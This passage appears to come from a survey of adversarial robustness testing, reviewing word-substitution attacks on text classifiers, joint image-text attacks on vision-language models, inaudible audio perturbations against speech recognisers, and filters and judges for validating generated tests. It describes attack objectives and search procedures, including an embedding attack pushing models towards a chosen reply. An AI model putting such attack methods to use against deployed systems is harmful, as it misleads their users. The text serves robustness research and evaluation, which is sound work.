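4. Query the model. If any remaining substitute changes the answer, the search keeps the one whose sentence is most similar to the seed and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the probability most and moves to the next word.

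Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which uses an evolutionary search. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

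They then used human judgements to set stricter thresholds, raising the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 and setting the minimum between whole sentences to 0.98. They also rejected any substitution that introduced an error the grammar checker could detect. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT, a language model trained here as a classifier. The first three datasets contain reviews, and the last two contain sentence pairs for entailment.

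| Dataset | Meaning preserved, before | Meaning preserved, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold had the largest effect. Without it, success on Movie Review rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Success rose to 28.7% without the sentence threshold and to 11.6% without the grammar check.

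The limits also explained why TextFooler had seemed the better attack. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same strict limits, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), though it needed about 4,400 queries per text compared with TextFooler's 27. Attack success rates are a poor way to compare searches unless the text limits are the same.

### How readers judge the altered texts

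When strict limits lower an attack's success rate, some of the texts they exclude may still be valid. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about reviews of at most 50 words, taken from nine attacks that replace words. Participants labelled the reviews as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered them.

| Texts | Given the correct label | Suspected of alteration |
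|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

People misread 28.1% of the altered texts, but they also misread 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points.

TextFooler's texts kept their label almost as often as the originals, although people gave them only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. A review can change in many ways and still be negative, so the strict thresholds probably excluded many valid tests of sentiment classifiers. Questions about images leave less room for such changes because the answer can depend on a single number or preposition.

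BERT-Attack and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the context. A suggested word may not mean the same as the original, since "good" and "bad" fit many of the same sentences. In texts they already suspected of being altered, participants found 30.3% of the words changed by BERT-Attack and 45.0% of those changed by TextFooler. BERT-Attack's changes were therefore harder to find, and it also changed the label more often. Across all nine attacks, participants found 45.3% of the changed words, and 52.4% in a separate task where they knew how many to look for.

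Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that texts with a larger share of changed words looked more suspicious but were no more likely to receive the wrong label. Limiting how many words change can therefore make edits less noticeable without helping to preserve the correct label.

### Rewriting and checking with language models

Newer tests often have a language model rewrite the text and use other models to check the result. Chen and Besenk tested this on classifiers of film reviews, news articles and software issue reports. They found the most influential word by masking each word in turn, then had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, remove it or replace it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". They kept a rewrite if its two-way entailment score was above 0.08 and its log-perplexity rose by no more than 0.3.

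Checking the edited texts greatly reduced the apparent failure rates. Deleting the influential word changed the decision of DistilBERT, a small language model, on 17.6% of film reviews before filtering and 1.7% after. For rewriting by a language model, the rate fell from 7.1% to 2.5%. Averaged over all models and datasets, 4.6% of rewrites and 1.5% of deletions changed the decision and passed both checks. People judged 74.1% of the rewrites both fluent and label-preserving, compared with 19.3% of the deletions.

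People judged that 94.7% of the texts that passed the entailment check had kept their label. The published counts give this figure only if the columns for false positives and false negatives are swapped. As printed, they give 73%. The swapped version is more plausible because about 82% of all the texts would then have kept their label, which fits the 74% to 90% reported for the individual methods. With the columns swapped, the check also rejected 66 of the 245 texts that people considered valid.

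An entailment threshold of 0.08 is very low. Chen and Besenk chose it by looking at how quickly the number of retained failures fell as the threshold rose, and did not ask people which rewrites were valid. In one of their examples, "a fresh perspective" becomes "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". That edit arguably reverses the review, yet it scores 0.65, well above the threshold. The method would need a new threshold, set with human judgements, before anyone used it on questions about images.

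### Changing the image and the text together

Combined tests usually set separate limits,

d_image(x, x′) ≤ ε_image and d_text(t, t′) ≤ ε_text,

but the correct answer depends on the pair. If two dogs stand on the left of a picture and none on the right, mirroring it changes the answer to the example question from "yes" to "no". Replacing "left" with "right" does the same. Making both changes keeps the answer at "yes". A filter that checks each change separately would reject this valid test.

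Most joint attacks on image-text matching reduce the similarity between the features of the altered image and those of the altered caption. Co-Attack (2022) changes the text first, then changes the image so that its features move away from those of the altered text, which keeps the two changes from canceling out. SGA (2023) uses several captions and several resized copies of each image so that the perturbation depends less on one image-text pair.

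Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, present a method called SADCA that goes back and forth between image and text for five rounds. With f and g as the image and text encoders, mₖ as matching captions and nₖ as 20 unrelated ones, part of its image objective is

minimise Σₖ cos(f(x′), g(mₖ)) − 0.2 Σₖ cos(f(x′), g(nₖ)).

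The image therefore moves away from its own captions and towards those of other pictures. The search also uses random crops of the image and pairs of captions joined together. It may change the image by at most 8/255, and BERT-Attack may replace one word of the text with one of ten candidates.

The table shows how often attacks stopped the correct caption from ranking first for a Flickr30k image. The attacks were computed on ALBEF, an older VLM, and transferred to two others.

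| Attack | What it changes | TCL | CLIP (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | image | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| BERT-Attack | text | 12.6% | 29.3% |
| Co-Attack | both | 39.5% | 29.8% |
| SGA | both | 87.9% | 36.7% |
| SADCA | both | 98.5% | 81.1% |

On CLIP, Co-Attack did barely better than replacing one word and leaving the image unchanged. SADCA's much higher rate shows that joint attacks have become much better at disrupting matches, but in some of those cases the model may be right to reject the match. If the attack replaces "dog" with "cat", the caption should no longer rank first for a picture of a dog. The search favours such replacements because it looks for text that matches the image less well. The paper's main text reports no check that the altered captions are still true.

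The same problem affects its test of newer VLMs, in which the models must say whether the altered image shows what the altered caption describes. SADCA's success rate was 86.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.6% on GPT-5 and 79.0% on Claude 4.5, compared with 14.4%, 23.9% and 21.8% for unaltered pairs. If the change has made the caption false, "no" is the right answer. Without results for the altered images with their original captions, readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from real errors.

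### Penalties for fluency and meaning

Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, replace the word limit with penalties. They train a surrogate model that turns an image and a question into one vector, close to the vector of the correct answer. The attack changes both the image and the question to move the two vectors apart, with an image limit of 8/255.

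Gradients can't move a word directly, so the search keeps a probability for every vocabulary item at each position in the question. At the position of "left", for example, it might lower the probability of "left" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raise that of "right" from 0.1 to 0.7. Drawing from the final probabilities gives a question that a user could type. The text search minimises

cos(r, a) + λ₁ · NLL(t′) + λ₂ · ρ(t, t′),

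where r is the vector of the image and question, a is the vector of the answer, NLL is the question's negative log-likelihood under a language model, and ρ is a penalty based on BERTScore that grows as the meaning moves away from the seed.

Like the penalties in image attacks, these two set no maximum on the size of a change. They also do little to prevent the changes that matter most in the example, because "Are there ten dogs on the right?" is about as fluent as the seed and most of its tokens still match.

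On 1,000 VQA questions that the tested models had answered correctly, the attack changed the output in 94.3% of cases for ViLT, 91.0% for BLIP and 80.4% for GIT, another image-to-text model. Co-Attack's rates for the same models were 35.1%, 14.2% and 51.2%. Ramesh Babu and colleagues count any changed output as a success and report no human check of the altered questions, so some successes may be correct answers to questions whose meaning had changed.

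### A distance limit in embedding space

Fang and colleagues limit the text change by its L2 size in the model's embedding space. Their method, MMAS, looks for one image perturbation and one text perturbation that work across many inputs and lead the model to a chosen reply, such as "I am sorry". If e is the embedding of the prompt, the altered embedding is

e′ = e + δ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.5.

A limit on changes to word embeddings resembles a pixel limit, but words are isolated points in embedding space, whereas nearly every point in pixel space becomes an image after slight rounding. Suppose "left" is at (1.0, 0.0) and "right" is at (1.0, 0.6). Moving "left" by (0.0, 0.45) stays within the limit but ends at (1.0, 0.45), where there is no word. The nearest word is "right", but it is 0.6 from "left", so rounding to it breaks the limit and can reverse the answer. If the perturbation were small enough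 that "left" was still the nearest word, rounding would undo the attack.

The paper's main text does not describe a step that turns the altered embedding back into words, so the result tests a model that accepts vectors directly and is not evidence about questions a user could type. But Fang and colleagues describe the attack as needing only queries, and report success rates of 41.3% on Gemini 2.0, 37.9% on GPT-4o and 49.6% on Claude 3.5. The public interfaces of these models accept written prompts, and the main text does not explain how the text perturbation reached them. The main text also gives two different image limits, 8/255 and 16/255.

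The results without the text perturbation are more relevant to ordinary use, because that perturbation changes the text's embedding in a way that has not been shown to correspond to any written prompt. On LLaVA with generated pictures, the average similarity between the model's reply and "I am sorry" was 0.424 for unaltered inputs, 0.693 with only the image perturbation and 0.872 with both.

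## Limiting changes to audio

A digital recording of speech typically stores 16,000 numbers per second, called samples, that trace the sound wave. A tester can change each sample slightly, using the same gradient search as for pixels. The tested models are usually speech recognisers, which turn a recording into text, or audio-language models, which take a recording and a written question and return an answer.

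### Relative loudness

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared the peak of the perturbation δ with the peak of the seed x in decibels:

20 · log₁₀( max|δ| / max|x| ).

If the perturbation peaks at 0.01 and the speech peaks at 0.5, the ratio of the peaks is 0.02 and the relative loudness is −34 dB. Halving the perturbation lowers the relative loudness by 6 dB.

Carlini and Wagner altered 100 recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, transcribed each one as ten different wrong phrases they had chosen. They succeeded every time. The sound they added was on average 31 dB quieter than the recording, which they compare to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. *WaveGuard* (2021), however, describes added sound with a peak of 500 on the 16-bit scale, which runs to 32,768, as fairly perceptible. If the speech peaks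 at half the scale, that added sound is 30 dB quieter, which is close to Carlini and Wagner's average.

Relative loudness doesn't determine whether people hear a change, because the perturbation and the recording may peak at different moments. Suppose the speaker in the example pauses, and the background noise in the pause peaks at 0.002. The perturbation is 34 dB below the loudest syllable but 14 dB above the noise in the pause. Audibility also depends on frequency. A loud tone can hide a faint one of nearly the same pitch, but may leave it audible if their pitches are far apart. Hiding one sound with another is a form of masking, the effect that also makes grain hard to see in an image of gravel.

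Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested the decibel measure with 18 listeners. They used one-second recordings of commands such as "yes" and "left", and made perturbations that each had to work on any recording of one command. Their average relative loudness was below −40 dB for every command, while earlier papers had accepted anything below −32 dB. In an ABX test, listeners heard the original and altered clips in random order, then heard one again and said which it was. They were right 97.2% of the time for quiet clips, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

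Each of these figures comes from only 36 trials, so the true rate for loud clips could be as high as 72%. If people guess when they hear no difference, a rate of 72% would mean that up to 44% heard a difference. The perturbations did not stop people from recognising the commands. Listeners misidentified 13 of 216 clips, and 9 of those 13 had not been perturbed.

To find where the noise stood out, Vadillo and Santana separated the spoken part of each clip, which holds 95% of the clip's energy, from the background around it. When they compared average levels in the background instead of peaks in the whole clip, about half the perturbations were above −20 dB. They did not play listeners perturbations made for a single recording, which can be quieter and which they considered imperceptible.

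### Masking thresholds

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) and *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single loudness limit with a separate threshold for each frequency at each moment. Qin and colleagues calculate these thresholds in five steps.

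1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or about an eighth of a second, and compute the strength of each frequency in each window. This is the short-time spectrum.
2. Convert the strengths to decibels, with the loudest component set to 96 dB.
3. Find the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that people could hear in silence and that are the strongest in their neighbourhood.
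4. Estimate how much each masker raises the hearing threshold at nearby frequencies, and combine the results with the threshold in silence. This gives a masking threshold θ(k) for each frequency k.
5. Compute the perturbation's level p(k) on the same scale and penalise only the part above the threshold.

With K frequencies in a window, the penalty for that window is

(1/K) Σₖ max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 ).

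The following invented example uses a 30 dB perturbation at each of three frequencies. The thresholds during the pause are roughly those of a person with normal hearing in silence.

| Frequency | Threshold during a vowel | Excess | Threshold in a pause | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 45 dB | 0 | 6 dB | 24 |
| 1,000 Hz | 50 dB | 0 | 3 dB | 27 |
| 4,000 Hz | 20 dB | 10 | −3 dB | 33 |
| Penalty | | 3.3 | | 28 |

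The same perturbation produces a perceptual distance more than eight times as large in the pause as under the vowel, which pushes the search towards placing it under the vowel and at lower frequencies.

Qin and colleagues found it hard to bring a large perturbation below the thresholds directly, so they first ran an ordinary search under a peak limit. They then removed that limit and minimised the recognition loss plus α times the penalty, raising α while the recogniser still returned the chosen sentence and lowering it when it didn't. As with image penalties, some of the perturbation can remain above the threshold.

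Schönherr and colleagues took their thresholds from MP3 compression, which discards sounds that people are unlikely to hear. They shrank the gradient wherever the perturbation was close to its limit, instead of adding a penalty. A tolerance let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by a set number of decibels.

They attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser, and counted word errors against the sentence they wanted it to return, so a low error rate means a successful attack. After 500 steps on speech, the rate was 2% without thresholds, 11% with a tolerance of 40 dB, 36% with 20 dB and 138% with no tolerance. The rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser may insert extra words. The paper's headline success rate of 98% matches its result for speech with the 40 dB tolerance and up to 5,000 steps. With no tolerance, 91 of 100 attacks on music still succeeded within 5,000 steps, so strict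 thresholds mainly made the search slower.

### What listeners heard

Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people transcribe recordings through headphones in a soundproofed room. The word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody could make out the hidden sentence. In a separate test, 27 people rated the sound quality and preferred the versions made with hearing thresholds to those made without, but they usually rated the original highest. The changes were therefore audible, but they did not make the speech harder to transcribe.

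Qin and colleagues made Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, return the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings they tried. They then asked 77 online listeners three questions, similar to the three types used in image studies. The last column is for an attack using Carlini and Wagner's method, which has no masking penalty.

| Listener's answer | Untouched | With masking penalty | Carlini–Wagner |
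|---|---|---|---|
| "This clip contains noise" | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| "These two clips differ" | 15% | 24% | 76% |
| Picked the original from a pair | 50% expected | 66% | 82% |

The clips made with the masking penalty seemed about as clean as the originals when heard alone, but some people could tell the two apart in direct comparison. If listeners who hear no difference guess, a score of 66% means that about 32% heard a difference.

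*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that online studies can't establish that a change is imperceptible, because researchers don't control participants' hearing or equipment. It recommends soundproof rooms and controlled headphones. By that standard, the 24% could be too low, since someone with poor headphones might miss a change that others would hear.

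### Signal-to-noise ratio, PESQ and ViSQOL

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares average power P instead of peaks:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( P(x) / P(δ) ) dB.

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Suppose the speech that peaks at 0.5 has a root-mean-square level of 0.05, and every sample of the perturbation is 0.01 or −0.01. The relative loudness is still −34 dB, but the SNR is only 14 dB. A paper that reports "30 dB" therefore has to specify the measure.

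SNR also doesn't account for masking. In the experiments on Kaldi, successful attacks with a tolerance of 20 dB had an SNR of 21.8 dB. Those with no tolerance had a lower SNR, 19.4 dB, even though they had less sound above the hearing thresholds. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the perturbations lowered speech quality, as measured by PESQ, less than random noise of the same energy did. The paper attributes this to the perturbations avoiding the highest and lowest frequencies.

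PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) uses handwritten rules to predict how people would rate speech that has passed through a telephone system. ViSQOL compares small patches of the spectrograms of the original and altered recordings, using a measure related to SSIM, and converts the result into a predicted rating. Both are designed to rank noticeable losses of quality, not to find the point where a change becomes audible.

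### Distances learned from listeners

Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020), in *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, asked listeners whether two short recordings were exactly the same, and collected about 55,000 answers. After each answer, a program estimated the strength at which that listener would just notice the change, and used that strength for the next pair. As a result, nearly half the answers were "same".

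Their measure, DPAM, compares the features F of a neural network in much the same way as LPIPS:

D(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / TₗCₗ) ‖ wₗ ⊙ (Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(x′)) ‖₁,

where layer l has Tₗ moments and Cₗ channels, w holds the channel weights, and the norm adds up absolute differences. A small extra network converts D into a prediction of whether a listener will say "different". DPAM therefore learns where differences become audible, which the choices used to fit LPIPS can't show.

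In *CDPAM*, Manocha, Jin and colleagues (2021) added about 30,000 judgements of which of two recordings sounded closer to a reference, so that the data covered larger differences. They also trained the network to separate how a recording sounds from what it contains. The table compares the measures on three sets of recordings. The correlations are with average quality ratings, and the percentages show how often a measure matched people's judgements of which recording was closer.

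| Measure | Subtle high-frequency differences: correlation | The same: choices | Removal of echo: correlation | Ordinary degradations: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.00 | 49.0% | 0.14 | 43.0% |
| PESQ | 0.21 | 38.1% | 0.85 | 86.1% |
| ViSQOL | 0.13 | 44.4% | 0.75 | 84.2% |
| DPAM | 0.61 | 87.7% | 0.45 | 71.8% |
| CDPAM | 0.65 | 75.9% | 0.93 | 87.7% |

When recordings differed only subtly, PESQ and ViSQOL agreed with people less often than random guessing would. This is a serious weakness for adversarial audio, where the change is supposed to be subtle. DPAM did best on choices between these recordings but did poorly on the larger differences left by echo removal.

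DPAM and CDPAM were trained on listeners' judgements of noise, echo, compression, dropouts and similar faults, but not of adversarial perturbations. Both measures are also differentiable, so an adversarial search that uses one as its limit could exploit the measure's errors, as happens with LPIPS.

*Attacking UTMOS* (2026) gives an example with UTMOS, a neural network that predicts speech quality. The attack severely degraded the sound while keeping the UTMOS score steady. The paper also tested attacks meant to change the score while preserving the sound. Fourteen people rated those clips, the originals and clips with random noise, and PESQ correlated with their ratings at 0.90 across individual clips. This is good evidence that PESQ tracks listeners' ratings when the search targets something other than PESQ. But listeners rated every type of attacked clip differently from the originals,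 so the result doesn't show that PESQ can detect the point where a change becomes audible.

One way to close the gap is to collect listeners' judgements of adversarial audio. For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), 200 volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of original and perturbed music clips, with the perturbations made by six types of attack. A measure fitted to ratings of music may not work for speech, which has pauses that most music lacks.

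### Playing the sound through air

In the attacks on DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo described so far, the altered file went directly into the recogniser. If the file is played aloud instead, the loudspeaker, room and microphone all change the sound. When Qin and colleagues simulated room echo, their masked perturbations never produced the chosen sentence. They then searched for perturbations that worked across many randomly chosen simulated rooms. With the masking penalty included, these succeeded about 50% of the time in new simulated rooms, but 83% of listeners heard noise in the clips, compared with 6% for clean recordings. Qin and colleagues did not play the clips in a real room.

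*Imperio* (2019) successfully attacked Kaldi with audio played through a loudspeaker, even without a direct line between the loudspeaker and the microphone. Its search can run with or without hearing thresholds. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) combines a masking penalty with a simulation of the loudspeaker and microphone, and tests the attack with a portable speaker and a laptop.

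*Dompteur* (2021) also uses masking thresholds as a defence. It removes sounds that people can't hear before the audio reaches the speech recogniser, so an attack has to use audible ones. Its listening tests confirmed that the resulting perturbations were easier to hear. The thresholds are still used to limit attacks, as in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), which attacks systems that remove noise from speech, using tolerances from 0 to 40 dB and an additional L2 limit.

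Some newer attacks preserve the words but lower the sound quality. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes attacks on programs that turn speech into tokens for a language model. Listeners compared the altered recordings with the originals and rated the altered ones 4.32 out of 5 for preserving the content but only 3.01 for audio quality. Such a recording can still be a valid test of transcription.

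### Tests of audio-language models

There is little evidence on how current audio-language models respond to small adversarial changes. *SoundBreak* (2026) changes only the sound to attack models that process sound, images and text. On VideoLLaMA2, the attack's success rate was 49.2% with a perturbation budget of 0.3, 51.9% with 0.7 and 73.5% with 1.0. The paper reports that a larger budget did not always help. Since a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, any drop in success must come from the search for a perturbation.

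*TransferBreaker* (2026) tests fine-tuned speech recognisers with a separate perturbation for each recording. Any wrong transcript counts as a successful attack, and the altered file goes straight into the model. These conditions favour the attacker, so the results don't apply to sound played in a room.

Other tests use changes that anyone would hear. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) tests models with questions about recordings that have white noise added at SNRs from 20 to −20 dB, or some or all of the sound replaced by silence. At −20 dB, the noise has 100 times the power of the recording, and the paper describes a correct answer as highly unlikely. A failure at that level may show only that the model could no longer get the information it needed from the recording.

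*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) adds a synthetic voice to recordings. The voice repeats a wrong answer and is at most about as loud as the original sound. Accuracy fell sharply for both Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, though slightly less for Qwen. The original sound is still there, so a person could ignore the voice and answer correctly. The test shows that speech can distract these models from other sounds, but it doesn't show how they respond to changes near the threshold of hearing.

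The wording of a question can affect a model's accuracy even if the audio stays the same. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) found that rephrasing the wrong options lowered accuracy more than the other changes it tested. It also found that models can answer some questions from the text alone. Testers can detect this by leaving out the recording, similar to the blank-image check for VLMs.

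## Accepting and rejecting generated tests

Black-box testing of a VLM usually has four steps. A program generates variants of a seed image, a seed text or both. An acceptance filter discards variants whose correct answer has probably changed. The tester runs the model on the rest and compares its outputs with the seed's reference answers. An oracle, which can be a person or another model, then decides which mismatches are real errors.

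Testers need the last step because an output can change for several reasons. Suppose the seed is a photograph of two dogs, the question is "How many dogs are there?" and the reference answer is "two". If the model answers "one" for an edited copy, that is a failure only if the copy still clearly shows two dogs. The edit may have merged the dogs into one, which makes "one" correct, or damaged the picture so badly that the question has no clear answer. If the model answers "a pair", it is right, but the reference answers may not include that wording.

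### Bad images that pass simple filters

*Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) compares two altered copies of a handwritten 1. One has lost most of its stroke, while the other shows the whole digit, rotated and rescaled. Only the second is still a 1, but a filter based on pixel distance rates the first as closer to the seed image because fewer of its pixels have changed.

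A simplified digit might be a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 tall on a black 28×28-pixel image. Erasing the lower three quarters of the stroke changes 30 pixels, for a mean squared error of 30/784 = 0.038. Moving the stroke two pixels sideways changes 80 pixels, for an error of 0.102. Any limit on mean squared error that accepts the moved digit therefore also accepts the mostly erased one.

Newer measures have trouble with edits made by generative models. In *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had 20 doctoral students score edited images from 0 to 5, based on whether the edit followed the instruction, left everything else unchanged and looked realistic. Two students scored each type of edit. Four of the edits replaced part of a dog photograph by putting the dog in a library or giving it clothes, glasses or bionic legs.

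The table compares the students' realism scores, averaged over these four edits, with two automatic measures of realism. The Inception Score rises when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the collection. The Fréchet distance measures how much the features of the edited images differ from those of real images. InstP2P is an image generator trained to follow editing instructions. The other three models write a description of the edited image for a separate generator.

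| Editing system | Inception Score (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Realism score from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 14.5 | 88.1 | 3.6 |
| CogVLM | 13.7 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4V | 14.8 | 88.7 | 3.7 |
| InstP2P | 23.9 | 94.0 | 3.9 |

The Inception Score ranks the systems in the same order as people do, but the Fréchet distance puts people's favourite last. Four systems are too few to show that the Inception Score is reliable. Wang and colleagues point out that both measures reflect variety as well as realism, so a system can get a better score by producing more varied edits, even if they are no more realistic.

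CLIP similarity hardly distinguished the systems. To check whether an edit had changed the rest of the picture, the researchers compared CLIP embeddings of the parts that should have stayed the same. The average similarity was between 0.95 and 0.97 for every system and every edit, while the students' average scores ranged from 2.5 to 4.5. Most of these images would probably have passed a minimum similarity of 0.90, including many in which people saw unwanted changes.

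Unrealistic images can inflate a failure rate. When the edit changed the background to a library, InstP2P's images caused errors in 11.2% to 13.2% of tests on three image classifiers, compared with 4.4% to 7.6% for the other systems. People also gave InstP2P's library images the lowest realism score, 2.6. But InstP2P followed this instruction better than the other systems, which often left the background unchanged, so the failure rates alone can't show how many errors came from unrealistic images.

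*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) uses human assessors to check whether a generated input is valid and whether it keeps its seed's label. An input can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, a clean handwritten 5 is a valid image, but it is a bad test if it was generated from a 3 and the expected answer is still "3".

### How VLTest generates variants

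Duan and colleagues designed VLTest to check the correct answer for every failure it reports. It edits images with VQGAN, a neural network that represents a 256×256-pixel picture as a 32×32 grid of codes. Each code is one of 8,192 reusable entries in a codebook, and a decoder turns the grid back into a picture.

VLTest finds the 15 most common codes in the grid and replaces each one everywhere it occurs. A variant of rank r uses the r-th nearest code in the codebook, so higher ranks change the codes more. VLTest alternates between low and high ranks rather than going in order. If there were only eight ranks, it would try them in the order 1, 5, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4, 8. Even a short run therefore covers the whole range, but many variants are far from the seed, and the filters have to remove those that are too far.

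For text, a paraphrasing model first writes five versions of the seed. A second language model then suggests replacements for up to five words in each version, except names and numbers. VLTest keeps up to 4,000 of the resulting texts, those with sentence embeddings closest to the seed's.

Three filters remove unsuitable variants before the tested model receives them.

- **Text.** An entailment model must give a probability of at least 0.80 that the seed text entails the variant, and at least 0.80 that the variant entails the seed.
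- **Image.** The similarity between the image embeddings of the variant and the seed must be at least 0.90.
- **Pair.** A third filter scores how well the image and the text match. If the seed's caption matches its image, the variant must keep at least 95% of the seed's score. If the caption doesn't match, the variant's score may rise by at most 0.05.

For example, if a matching pair scores 0.30, its variants need at least 0.285. If a mismatched pair scores 0.10, its variants may score at most 0.15. In visual reasoning, which here means judging whether a statement about two pictures is true, VLTest uses the 95% rule for true statements. It has no pair rule for false statements or open questions, because the score is a poor indicator of the correct answer. For instance, "What colour is the wall?" suits a picture of a wall equally well whatever colour the wall is.

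Duan and colleagues fixed all the thresholds in a pilot with 20 seeds per task and left those seeds out of the main experiment, so they could not tune the filters to the final results.

### How well the filters work

To evaluate the filters, Duan and colleagues sampled 3,000 text variants and 3,000 image variants before filtering. They used VLTest's VLM judge to label whether each variant's correct answer was unchanged. Precision is the share of accepted variants whose correct answer was unchanged, and recall is the share of variants with an unchanged correct answer that the filter accepted.

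| Filter | Answer kept, before filtering | Variants accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.8% | 70.8% | 93.1% | 83.6% |
| Image | 86.5% | 82.7% | 95.4% | 91.2% |
| Pair | – | 74.6% | 91.7% | 86.0% |

Of 1,000 text variants, 788 keep the correct answer and 212 change it. The filter accepts 708, of which 659 keep the answer and 49 change it. It removes 77% of the bad variants but also rejects 129 good ones. These figures are only as reliable as the judge, because they measure agreement with its decisions rather than with people's.

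Bad variants, which change the correct answer, make up a larger share of the changed outputs than of the accepted variants. Suppose the filter accepts 1,000 variants, of which 931 keep the correct answer and 69 change it. If the model makes an error on 10% of the first group, it produces 93 failures. If its output changes for 25% of the second group, often because it notices the new content, it produces another 17 changed outputs, which may be correct. These 17 are 15% of the 110 changed outputs, although only 7% of the accepted variants were bad. Testers therefore still need a judge even when the filter has high precision.

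### From changed outputs to confirmed failures

VLTest calls a test a candidate when the model's output doesn't match any of the seed's reference answers. The judge, Llama-4-Maverick, first receives the seed, its reference answers and the variant, and decides whether the correct answer is still the same. This first call doesn't include the tested model's output, so the output can't influence that decision. In a second call, the judge also receives the output and decides whether it is correct. A candidate becomes a confirmed failure only if the correct answer is unchanged and the output is wrong.

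The main experiment used six task-model combinations, covering image-text matching, visual reasoning and VQA v2. Each combination had 100 seeds that the model answered correctly. For every seed, VLTest ran 500 image variants, 500 text variants and 1,000 pairs in which both the image and the text were altered. This produced 148,314 candidates.

| Judge's decision | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
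| Confirmed failure | 121,235 | 81.7% |
| Correct answer had changed | 21,961 | 14.8% |
| Invalid input, or judge undecided | 3,065 | 2.1% |
| Output was correct | 2,053 | 1.4% |

All the correct outputs in the last row come from VQA v2, where an answer can be right without matching the reference wording. The other two tasks have only two possible answers, so an answer that doesn't match the reference is wrong unless the correct answer has changed.

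Image edits produced valid tests more often than text edits did. The judge confirmed 86.3% to 91.6% of candidates in which only the image had changed, 77.0% to 86.8% of those in which only the text had changed, and 75.0% to 83.0% of those in which both had changed. The text figure was lowest in visual reasoning, where statements often depend on a count or on a word such as "all". Counting every changed output as a failure would therefore overstate the failures from text edits more than those from image edits.

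The filters also reduce this exaggeration. On three of the six combinations, the judge confirmed 81.6% of candidates with the filters and 71.8% without them. If a tester compared two generators by counting changed outputs, the one with weaker filters could seem better at finding failures only because it changed the correct answer more often.

The 148,314 candidates amount to about 247 for each seed and model, and many may expose the same weakness. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the totals count failing inputs, not distinct faults.

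### Checking the judge against people

Nine graduate students checked a sample of the judge's decisions without knowing what those decisions were. Like the judge, they decided on the correct answer before seeing the tested model's output. Two students labelled each input, and a third settled disagreements. The students agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures VLTest reported, depending on the task and the type of failure.

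If the precision were 90% across all 121,235 confirmed failures, about 12,000 of them would not be real. The judge sometimes missed a change in the correct answer or marked a correct answer wrong because of its wording. It may also be biased towards judging the answer unchanged, because it receives the seed's reference answers as a guide.

The samples are small, so the percentages are rough. For visual reasoning, the estimate of 88.8% has a 95% confidence interval from 74.5% to 96.6%. With 40 labelled failures, even 37 agreements give an interval from 79.6% to 98.4%. A difference of a few percentage points between two test methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

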